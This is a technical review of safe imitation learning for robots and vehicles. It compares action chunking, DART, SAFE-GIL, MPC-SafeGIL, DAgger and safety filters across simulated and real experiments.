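If a system is stable by itself, so that the effects of a wrong action die out even when nobody corrects it, action chunking can prevent exponential growth without any disturbances. Suppose

x⁺ = 0.5x + u,

and the expert does nothing, while the learner wrongly applies u = 0.6x. If the learner chooses a new action at every step, x grows by 10% each time. Suppose it instead commits to four actions at once and expects x to halve at each step. It then applies 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 times the initial x. After four steps, x has fallen to about 36% of its initial value, because the system's own stability outweighs the learner's mistake.

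Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks of actions, the total deviation is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task lasts. The proof requires the learner's plans to be stable under its own model of the dynamics, though that model can be wrong. The robot must also execute the whole chunk, because predicting several actions and executing only the first does not help. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success.

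A robot arm is usually stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller keeps it at the commanded position. HalfCheetah is not stable, and chunking made its policy much worse. A car that receives steering angles is also not stable, because if it points one degree off the road's direction and the wheel is held straight, it moves further and further from its lane. Chunking may still suit a car whose low-level controller follows a planned path.

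### Pushing the expert towards failure

Random noise seldom brings an expert close to danger. A hundred random pushes of one unit to the left or right typically add up to about 10 units, whereas a hundred pushes in the same direction add up to 100. SAFE-GIL, by Ciftci and colleagues, therefore always pushes towards the failure set. Before the demonstrations, an engineer computes a value function by reachability analysis, and its slope gives the most dangerous disturbance in every state, d*. At each step of a demonstration, the software then does the following:

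1. It draws a disturbance bound d̄ at random between 0 and a maximum, d̄_max.
2. It looks up the most dangerous disturbance of that size, d*(x; d̄).
3. It adds this disturbance to the expert's action and lets the vehicle execute the sum.
4. It stores the state with the expert's action alone.

Suppose the wheeled robot has an obstacle on its left and the software draws a bound of 0.4 radians per second. The expert turns right at 0.5, which is recorded as the action, but the disturbance pushes left at 0.4, so the robot turns right at only 0.1. The robot gets closer to the obstacle than the expert intended, so the next recorded state is more dangerous and the expert's correction there is more useful.

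Ciftci and colleagues vary the bound d̄ because constant pushes at the maximum could bring the vehicle too close to failure. The size of the learner's future errors is also unknown, and pushes of many sizes are more likely to cover them. They treat d̄ as an additional state variable that never changes, so that one calculation gives d* for every bound. If the calculation uses a grid, the grid needs one more dimension.

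SAFE-GIL therefore needs a dynamics model, a failure set and the vehicle's true state, but only while the expert demonstrates. In the taxiing experiment, the software used the aircraft's exact position to choose the disturbances, while the finished policy steered from camera images. Model errors also do less harm than in a safety filter, because a disturbance computed with a wrong model mostly just makes the demonstration less informative. Ciftci and colleagues' quadrotor model ignored control delays but still produced useful disturbances.

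The theorem on random noise does not cover SAFE-GIL's demonstrations, because the disturbances SAFE-GIL injects do not average to zero and can take up much of the control range.

### Replacing the grid with simulated runs

MPC-SafeGIL (Qiu et al., 2025) follows the same four steps but finds the disturbance by trying out actions in a simulator, so it needs no grid or explicit equations. It also doesn't need a new reachability calculation for every arrangement of obstacles, which matters when the engineer wants demonstrations in many random environments.

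Searching for the best control and the worst disturbance together would be expensive, so Qiu and colleagues use the subtraction from the braking example to reduce the two-player game to a problem with one player. To see why it works, let

x⁺ = f₁(x) + f₂(x)(u + d), with |u| ≤ ū, |d| ≤ d̄ and d̄ < ū.

Let V be the value function and g the amount by which one unit of input raises V at the next step. The controller wants to raise V, so it uses its full range in the direction of g and gains |g|ū. The disturbance pushes the other way with its full range and takes away |g|d̄. The result is

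|g|ū − |g|d̄ = |g|(ū − d̄).

A single player who chooses an input w with |w| ≤ ū − d̄ gains the same amount. At the end of the horizon, V is the distance to failure in both problems. Each step backwards from there changes both values equally, so they agree at all earlier times. With several inputs, the same argument applies to each one if each has its own limits.

The derivation requires dynamics of this form, called control-affine, and a disturbance that acts through the same channel as the control. A wind that pushes a car sideways does not qualify, because the steering cannot push the car sideways directly. The derivation also requires d̄ to be below ū, since otherwise the single player has no input left.

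The proof also treats V as linear over each time step, which is accurate only if the steps are short. Suppose x⁺ = x + u + d, with ū = 1, d̄ = 0.6, and obstacles at −0.5 and +0.5. The single player can stay at 0 forever. In the real game, the disturbance can respond to any action with a push of 0.6 that drives the vehicle into an obstacle in a single step. If the steps are a tenth as long, each push moves the vehicle only 0.06, and the controller has time to respond.

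Once the problem has one player, a sampling method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI) can solve it approximately:

1. The computer draws N random input sequences within the reduced bound, each H steps long.
2. It simulates each sequence from the current state and records the closest approach to the failure set.
3. It keeps the K sequences that stay furthest from failure and averages them, with more weight on the safer ones.
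4. It takes the first input of this average as the best escape, and the software pushes the vehicle at full strength in the opposite direction.

In step 3, a sequence whose closest distance to failure is J should have a weight proportional to exp(J/λ), where a smaller λ gives the safest sequences more of the weight. For example, if the closest distances of two sequences are 1.0 and 0.5 metres and λ = 0.5, their weights are 73% and 27%. The printed formula has exp(−J/λ), which would reverse these weights. This is probably a sign error, because the minus sign would be correct if J were a cost to be minimised. Even with the wrong sign, the average would include only sequences that step 3 had already selected as safe.

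Qiu and colleagues compared the sampled disturbances with those from a reachability grid for a simple car, in 100,000 random states where the disturbance's direction affects safety. They report a mean squared error of 0.19 and consider the methods consistent. With d̄ = 0.5, every disturbance is either −0.5 or +0.5, so each disagreement adds a squared error of 1. If the reported error uses the same units, the two methods chose opposite directions in about 19% of the states. The direction may make little difference in some of these states, but the methods agree less closely than readers might assume from the small error.

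The method also requires a lot of simulation. For the four-legged robot, Qiu and colleagues used N = 500 and H = 200, or 100,000 simulated steps for every disturbance. At their step length, a ten-second demonstration has 500 steps, so it needs 50 million simulated steps. Graphics processors can run many of these simulations at once. The simulator also has to be able to start from any state the expert reaches. For the quadrotor, the demonstrations took place in simulation, and only the finished policy flew the real aircraft.

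Qiu and colleagues also used the method on systems to which the proof does not strictly apply, such as the four-legged robot, whose full dynamics are a black box. They argue that most systems are approximately control-affine over small changes.

### How large should the disturbances be?

Larger disturbances make the finished policy safer, at least up to a point, but it performs the task less well. The table shows what happened when the two research groups changed only d̄_max, given as a share of the control range:

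| System | Largest disturbance | Runs ending in failure | Task cost in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (SAFE-GIL) | 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| | 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| | 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |
| Taxiing aircraft (SAFE-GIL) | 0.1 | 66% | 9.5 |
| | 0.3 | 63% | 12.6 |
| | 0.5 | 11% | 14.1 |
| Four-legged robot (MPC-SafeGIL) | 0.3 | 37% | not given |
| | 0.5 | 34% | not given |
| | 0.7 | 19% | not given |

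The wheeled robot's cost, which its MPC expert tries to minimise, rose by only 6% while collisions fell by almost two-thirds. The aircraft's cost, its mean squared distance from the runway's centreline, rose by 48%. Part of these increases may come from averaging only safe runs, since a safer policy also completes runs from difficult starting positions where a less safe policy would crash.

Ciftci and colleagues recommend disturbances of 20% to 30% of the control range as the best compromise between safety and performance. Their own aircraft results suggest that this range doesn't suit every task. At 30%, the policy still left the runway in 63% of runs, and the improvement came only between 30% and 50%. An engineer who had tested only 10% and 30% would probably have concluded that larger disturbances don't help.

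Both groups say that a large enough disturbance pushes the vehicle into states from which the expert cannot recover. None of the bounds in the table is large enough to show this, but the reduced input range gives an idea of when it happens. For example, if the disturbance cancels 60% of the wheeled robot's turning rate, the radius of its tightest turn grows from 1 metre to 2.5 metres, so the expert has to start avoiding an obstacle much earlier.

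### What disturbance injection still needs

Every version needs an expert who can recover from the disturbances. Each method then has its own further requirements:

| Method | Further requirements |
|---|---|
| Random noise of fixed size | a noise level |
| DART | a partly trained learner whose errors the engineer can measure, and a value for α |
| SAFE-GIL | a dynamics model, the vehicle's state during demonstrations, a failure set and a disturbance bound |
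| MPC-SafeGIL | a simulator that can start from any state, a failure set and a disturbance bound |

An expert who drives safely in ordinary conditions may still fail when software pushes the car towards a wall. If the expert fails to recover in one in every 1,000 disturbed runs, the probability of at least one crash in 200 demonstrations is about 18%. Ciftci and colleagues suggest a safety filter as a last resort during data collection. The value function they compute for the disturbances could provide this filter, but the dynamics model would then have to be accurate enough to keep the vehicle safe.

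The disturbances can also change how a person acts. DART's theory assumes that the supervisor's intended actions stay the same. This holds when the expert is a program, but Laskey and colleagues note that it may not hold for people. A driver who feels the wheel pull towards the verge may slow down or overcorrect, and the learner will copy that behaviour even when there is no disturbance.

Most vehicles can be disturbed safely only in a simulator or on a track with soft barriers. Some recent methods avoid disturbing the vehicle by changing the recordings afterwards. Park and Lee's *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) shifts the states in existing demonstrations and trains the policy to return from there to the recorded path. This made policies more robust on 51 simulated robot-arm tasks, without new demonstrations. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a model that learns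 which observations and actions occur together and generates new observation-action pairs. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) starts from recordings of an expert taking over from the learner. It estimates the noise from the learner's errors, much as DART does, and adds nearby states with corrective actions.

These methods avoid the danger of collecting disturbed demonstrations, but the expert never demonstrated the recoveries they add. A straight line back to the recorded path may pass through an obstacle or require a sharper turn than the vehicle can make. When an expert recovers from a real disturbance, the recording shows that the vehicle could make that recovery.

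SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL push the system only towards failures the engineer has listed. If the failure set contains the barriers but not the oncoming lane, the software may never push the car into that lane, so the learner may not practise leaving it. Disturbances also cannot supply information the learner lacks, so the imitation gap remains.

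## What do direct comparisons of the approaches show?

Judging which approach is safest requires experiments that test several methods on the same task, because the theorems bound different things. DAgger's theorem limits the average cost of the finished policy, a safety filter's theorem rules out failure as long as the model is right, and SAFE-GIL has no theorem of its own. In most of these experiments, disturbance injection made cloned policies safer, and on simulated walking robots it disrupted training far less than DAgger did. The evidence that injection beats safety filters is much weaker. The researchers who developed the injection methods also ran most of these experiments.

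### DART against DAgger in simulation

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated robots (Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) that had to move forward without falling. Humanoid is by far the most complex, with 376 state dimensions and 17 action dimensions. The expert was a neural network that could already walk, and the learner was a network of the same size. Each demonstration gave the learner only 50 labelled states, which made the task harder.

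DART and DAgger ended with about the same reward on all four robots, while behaviour cloning received less on Walker and Humanoid. The methods differed much more during data collection. On Humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. Laskey and colleagues did not count falls, but a walking robot that receives so little reward has probably fallen early in many of its runs.

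The final test was fair to DAgger, because Laskey and colleagues tried several values of β, the share of steps the expert controls, and kept the best one (0.5), while they left DART's noise unscaled. But they chose β for the quality of the finished policy, not for safe training. They also did not test a version of DAgger with a gate, which might have handed control to the expert before many of the bad runs went wrong.

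DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time on Humanoid because it retrained less often. DAgger retrained its network after each of 200 demonstrations, while DART collected 50 and then retrained after every 25. When DAgger followed DART's schedule, it also saved time but performed much worse on Humanoid. In an article about DART, Laskey and colleagues explain that a large batch of new data can change the policy so much that it no longer visits the states in the older data.

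Another experiment suggests that the amount of noise matters more than its shape. Laskey and colleagues replaced DART's noise with noise of random shape and varied its total variance. When the total variance was 0.5, the learners did as well as with DART, but much more or much less noise could make them far worse. The plain Gaussian noise that led to unsafe policies in the main experiment had 6 to 34 times this variance, depending on the robot. DART's practical advantage is that it estimates a suitable amount of noise from the learner's errors.

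*Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (K. C. and Lee, 2022) compared the same methods on a simulated drone with butterfly-like wings. The expert, an optimisation program, took more than 100 seconds to plan each 0.085-second wingbeat, so only a trained network could control the drone in real time. The drone had to hover after starting with an error of up to 1 on a combined scale of position, attitude and velocity.

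Cloning's error began to grow again after about 50 wingbeats. Once the drone had settled, DART kept the error below 0.0076 and DAgger kept it below 0.0204. The drone did not settle under DAgger until K. C. and Lee enlarged DAgger's network from 36 to 60 neurons and nearly doubled its initial data. When they added sensor noise, DAgger's error grew over time while DART's fell slightly.

DART and DAgger took almost the same computing time here, 131 and 132 minutes, because both had to run the slow optimisation program in every round. K. C. and Lee were promoting a third method, which needs no further help from the expert after the first recordings, so they had little reason to favour DART over DAgger. But they ran only five rounds and expected DAgger to need more. They also measured how closely the drone hovered rather than how often it crashed.

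### Disturbing human experts

In the experiment with a bottle in a cupboard, Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who had worked with robots before. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then three sets of 30 with no noise, moderate noise and stronger noise. The order of the three sets varied between people.

Moderate noise raised the success rate from 49% to 79%, a relative improvement of 62%, and stronger noise raised it to 72%. Each of the 12 policies was tested 20 times, so each percentage comes from 80 tests. The 30-point gap is too large to be explained by chance in the tests, although four other people might have coped better or worse with the noise. The person who started the final grasp did not know which policy the robot was using, which reduces the risk of bias.

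This test did not include DAgger. In the same group's earlier study with ten students, DAgger did worse than behavior cloning, but the students used a mouse to correct the robot's runs afterwards. Neither experiment compared disturbed demonstrations with live takeovers like those in HG-DAgger, which are a stronger alternative to disturbance injection than corrections made afterwards.

In another test, a robot learned from 50 demonstrations to pull a sheet over a bed. Laskey and colleagues report that, with unfamiliar objects lying on the bed, the robot covered 97% of it after training with DART and 63% after cloning. Unlike in the driving examples, the noise helped by making more of the expert's grasps miss, which gave the robot examples of failed grasps from which it could learn when to try again. The demonstrations used for cloning included too few failed grasps for the robot to learn to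 recognise them.

### Random disturbances and pushes towards failure

SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL push the expert towards failure, while DART imitates the learner's ordinary errors. The two groups behind the pushing methods compared them with DART and with random noise on four systems. The table shows whether each kind of disturbance made the finished policy safer than plain cloning:

| System | Random noise | DART | Pushes towards failure |
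|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | no | no | yes |
| Taxiing aircraft | no | no | yes |
| Four-legged robot | no | somewhat | yes |
| Racing car | yes | not tested | yes, the most |

Ciftci and colleagues trained each learner ten times for the wheeled robot and tested it from 100 random starting positions. SAFE-GIL's advantage over cloning was largest when there were few demonstrations, but its safe runs had a higher task cost than those of the cloned policies.

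Qiu and colleagues trained the four-legged robot in randomly generated rooms with four cylindrical obstacles and tested it in a new room. With 80 demonstrations, MPC-SafeGIL's policy was the safest in the comparison, but it still collided in about a quarter of its runs, which is too often to call the robot safe. In their separate test of disturbance sizes, the collision rate for the same bound was 19%.

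They also tested GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for behaviour that this network classifies as the expert's. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL's policies collided about as rarely as MPC-SafeGIL's but reached the goal much less often, because they circled an obstacle or narrowly missed the goal. With more demonstrations, the policies took more direct routes and collided more often.

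Pushing towards failure worked best on all four systems, which is good evidence that the direction of a disturbance matters when the aim is to avoid obstacles. The size of the advantage is less certain, because some of it may come from poorly chosen noise levels. The DART experiments showed that the amount of noise can determine the result, and neither group states how much Gaussian or uniform noise it injected.

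### DAgger with a bad adviser

DAgger did worse than cloning only in the racing test, which used the F1Tenth simulator. The learner used laser distance measurements to steer and set the speed. The expert was a short program that steered towards the nearest point on a mapped racing line. Qiu and colleagues trained each learner ten times and ran 100 tests of up to two laps.

Away from the racing line, this program's outputs become erratic and too aggressive, so DAgger collected many bad labels. MPC-SafeGIL got its labels from the same program but limited its disturbances to 20% of the control range, which probably kept the car closer to the line. MPC-SafeGIL's policy drove the furthest and collided the least.

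Qiu and colleagues then tried the best policy from each method on a new track. The average distance before a collision or the end of the lap was 68 metres for MPC-SafeGIL, 49 for Gaussian noise, 43 for uniform noise and 26 for cloning.

This experiment is better evidence about the expert than about DAgger. With an MPC expert on the real dirt track, DAgger did much better than cloning. A fair test of DAgger in the racing simulator would need a similar expert.

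### Flights with real quadrotors

In Ciftci and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, two of the four obstacle layouts were missing from the demonstrations. The behavior-cloned policy collided in 20% to 80% of its flights, depending on the layout, while SAFE-GIL's policy never collided.

Over all four layouts, the clone had 11 collisions in 20 flights and SAFE-GIL had none in 20. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But 20 flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, so the test shows a clear improvement but doesn't establish that the policy is safe.

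Qiu and colleagues collected their quadrotor demonstrations in simulation, using an MPC expert that had the position of every object. The learner received only eight distance measurements and its own horizontal velocity. In 100 simulated flights, 73% of MPC-SafeGIL's runs were safe, compared with 41% of the behavior-cloned policy's. On the real aircraft, MPC-SafeGIL succeeded in 9 of 12 flights and the cloned policy in 3 of 12. If the two policies were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this wide would appear in about 4% of such experiments.

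The clone also failed without crashing. It often backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even with an open gap in front of it. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight because the undisturbed expert rarely had to retreat. MPC-SafeGIL's expert had to retreat more often, and its learner could back off, turn and fly through the gap.

Qiu and colleagues also point out that the clone's success rate fell from 41% in simulation to 25% in reality, while MPC-SafeGIL's stayed about the same. Twelve flights are too few to confirm the clone's drop, because a policy that succeeds 41% of the time would succeed on three or fewer of 12 flights in about one experiment in five. A replay gives somewhat better evidence. When they restarted the clone in simulation from just before a real collision, it avoided the obstacle, which points to differences between the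 simulator and the real aircraft.

### Injection against safety filters

In the taxiing experiment, the aircraft had to reach the end of a runway using camera images. Ciftci and colleagues compared SAFE-GIL with a clone that had one of three filters. Each filter took over at the edge of the backward reachable tube, but they obtained the aircraft's position in different ways:

- A filter that received the true position from the simulator kept the aircraft on the runway.
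- A filter that estimated the position from images, after training on the demonstrations alone, hardly helped.
- A filter trained on 10,000 additional images from all over the runway reduced departures only slightly, because it intervened too rarely and too late.

With perfect information, the filter was safer than SAFE-GIL, whose policy left the runway in 11% of runs even with the largest disturbances. However, the aircraft stayed near the edge of the runway when the clone flew with the filter, while SAFE-GIL's policy turned back earlier and returned to the centreline. SAFE-GIL with a filter failed less often than SAFE-GIL alone and performed the task almost as well.

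The camera-based filters were weak baselines because they left no margin for errors in the estimated position. The comparison didn't include a filter that treated everything beyond 8 metres from the centreline as failure, instead of 10. Such a filter could have tolerated a sideways error of up to 2 metres, as long as its estimate of the heading was accurate.

On the real quadrotor, Ciftci and colleagues tested the filter in two of the four layouts. It prevented all collisions in one. In the other, the quadrotor collided in two of five flights with the filter, compared with three for the clone alone. SAFE-GIL's policy had no collisions in that layout, but with only five flights each, its advantage over the filter could easily be chance. If both methods were equally likely to collide, two collisions in ten flights would both occur with the filter 22% of the time.

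The explanation for the filter's two collisions is more convincing than the collision count. The filter's model assumed that the quadrotor tilts as soon as it receives a command, but the real aircraft responds with a delay. When Ciftci and colleagues simulated the flight from the moment the filter took over, leaving out the delay, the quadrotor stayed safe.

Qiu and colleagues tested a different kind of filter on the racing car, which took over whenever it predicted a collision within the next half second. The filter made both policies safer, but MPC-SafeGIL's policy collided less without the filter than the clone did with it.

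Half a second is a short warning for this car, which could receive speed commands of up to 20 metres per second. At that speed it travels 10 metres in half a second but needs 20 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 10 m/s². The filter would sometimes detect a collision too late for braking to prevent it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a filter that uses the full backward reachable tube would perform.

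### A result that favours a filter

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested a filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through forests using a depth camera. The cloned policy failed all 60 of its missions, although its typical error on recorded flights was only 0.02 metres per second. It had learned to repeat its last command, which is almost always right when an expert is flying smoothly but is useless once the aircraft starts to drift.

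DAgger raised the success rate to 21.1% of 180 missions, using a planner that labelled states and took over when a gate detected danger. A second round of training lowered the rate to 12.8%. Adding the filter to the first-round policy raised its success rate to 52.2% without retraining. Crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions, but the share that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%, so a good part of the flights saved from crashing never reached their goal.

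The filter stores obstacles the camera has seen in the last 15 seconds, limits the aircraft's speed towards them and restricts movement in directions the camera cannot see. It does not need a map, and its depth camera measures the distance to a tree directly. This may explain why it did better than the camera-based filters on the runway, which had to estimate the aircraft's position from the appearance of an image.

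This result also has limits. Lee developed and tested the filter in simulation and trained each version of the policy only once, although all six versions gained 30 to 34 percentage points. The aircraft averaged only about 1.2 to 1.4 metres per second, so it had far more time to react than a racing car does. In a pilot test, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while an early version of the filter was flying the aircraft. Lee then revised the filter, and the success rate was almost the same, at 52.1%, on the 144 missions not used for the revisions.

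Lee did not test disturbance injection. It might have reduced the clone's reliance on the last executed command, because after a disturbance that command no longer matches what the expert does next.

### DAgger and disturbances together

DAgger and disturbance injection can also work together. When Ciftci and colleagues added SAFE-GIL's disturbances to the expert's runs in DAgger, the wheeled robot was safer than with DAgger alone and performed its task better than with SAFE-GIL alone. Lemmel and colleagues note that LazyDAgger, one of the gated methods, also adds noise to the expert's actions.

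*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* gives a rare estimate of how much expert takeovers and noise each contribute, although it adds the noise to recordings afterwards instead of disturbing the expert. The expert, a planning program, took over whenever a simulated robot arm was about to collide or got stuck. In a flat, cluttered workspace, cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded in 68.0% of tests. Five rounds of takeovers raised this to 87.3%, and adding noise around the recorded takeovers raised it to 89.3%. Most of the gain came with the takeovers, but part of it may reflect the additional data, since the clone received no further demonstrations.

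In a three-dimensional task in which an arm had to reach a lever inside an engine, takeovers alone did not help. The cloned policy succeeded in 58.0% of tests, and the policy trained with two rounds of takeovers succeeded in 58.1%. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so the takeovers covered few of the states that mattered. With added noise, the success rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but these gains are uncertain because the standard errors were 4 to 5 points.

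The best amount of noise also changed during training in the flat workspace. Strong noise helped most in the first round, when the policy still made large errors. By the fourth round, a much smaller amount worked best. After the fifth, the strongest noise gave a worse policy than no noise (84.8% against 87.3%). A disturbance bound that suits early training may therefore be too large later.

### What the experiments do not count

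Success rates can hide collisions. *OVSegDT* (2025) trained a simulated robot with DAgger to search buildings for named objects. The robot almost always found its target in its training buildings, but in new buildings it collided more than 50 times per episode. The *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* experiments report only success rates, so a robot arm that stalls and one that hits the engine both count as failures.

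Most of the comparisons don't count crashes during training. Ciftci et al. and Qiu et al. count collisions by the finished policies, but not collisions by experts while the software was pushing them towards obstacles. Those collisions are the main risk of their methods, so leaving them out may make the methods look safer than they are. Laskey et al. measured performance during training, but they measured reward rather than crashes.

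A fair safety comparison counts crashes both during and after training. Suppose DAgger crashes a vehicle 20 times during training and its policy then crashes in 1% of runs, while an injection method crashes it 5 times during training and in 3% of runs afterwards. After 500 runs, DAgger has caused 25 crashes in total and injection 20. After 2,000 runs, the totals are 40 and 65. A study that reports only one phase could favour either method, depending on which phase it reports.

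Comparisons should also count the hours that experts spend. Demonstrating under disturbances may tire a person more than ordinary demonstration, and supervising DAgger may take hours in which the person hardly acts. No common benchmark records expert time, failures during training and failures after deployment for all three approaches.

The choice of competing methods also matters, because inventors usually know how to tune their own method better than the others. Ciftci and Bansal worked on both SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL, so the two methods' results do not independently confirm each other. The tests paired DAgger with a poor expert, and they paired filters with a model that ignored delay, a position estimate without a margin for error, or a look-ahead of half a second. These problems can occur in practice, but a careful engineer would try to fix them before giving up on either method.

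The following table sets out the requirements and weaknesses of each approach.

| Approach | What it needs | Risk during training | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | recorded demonstrations | only the expert's own mistakes | a bound on average cost, often too loose to be useful | drifts into states without examples |
| DAgger | an expert who can label any state the learner reaches | high, because a half-trained learner acts | a bound on the best policy's average cost, none on crashes during training | crashes while learning, or learns bad advice from far off the expert's path |
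| DAgger with a gate | an expert who is ready to take over | lower, but depends on timely takeovers | no guarantee of safe training | the gate misses a danger or the expert reacts too late |
| Safety filter | an accurate model, the failure set and a good state estimate throughout operation | low if the filter also runs during training | no failure under any disturbance within the bound, if the model and the state are right | delay or a wrong state estimate; a vehicle that is safe but stuck |
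| Imitation of a robust expert, such as tube MPC | a model during training and a bound on the learner's worst error | low, since a few demonstrations can be enough | safety as long as the learner's error stays within the bound | the learner makes a larger error than the engineer assumed |
| Random noise or DART | an expert who can recover and a suitable noise level | low with small noise | a bound on deviation from the expert for smooth systems, with random noise of suitable size | the noise rarely leads to the most dangerous states |
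| SAFE-GIL or MPC-SafeGIL | an expert who can recover, the failure set and a model or simulator | high on a real vehicle, because the software pushes it towards failure | none for the finished policy | disturbances of the wrong size, or a danger missing from the failure set |
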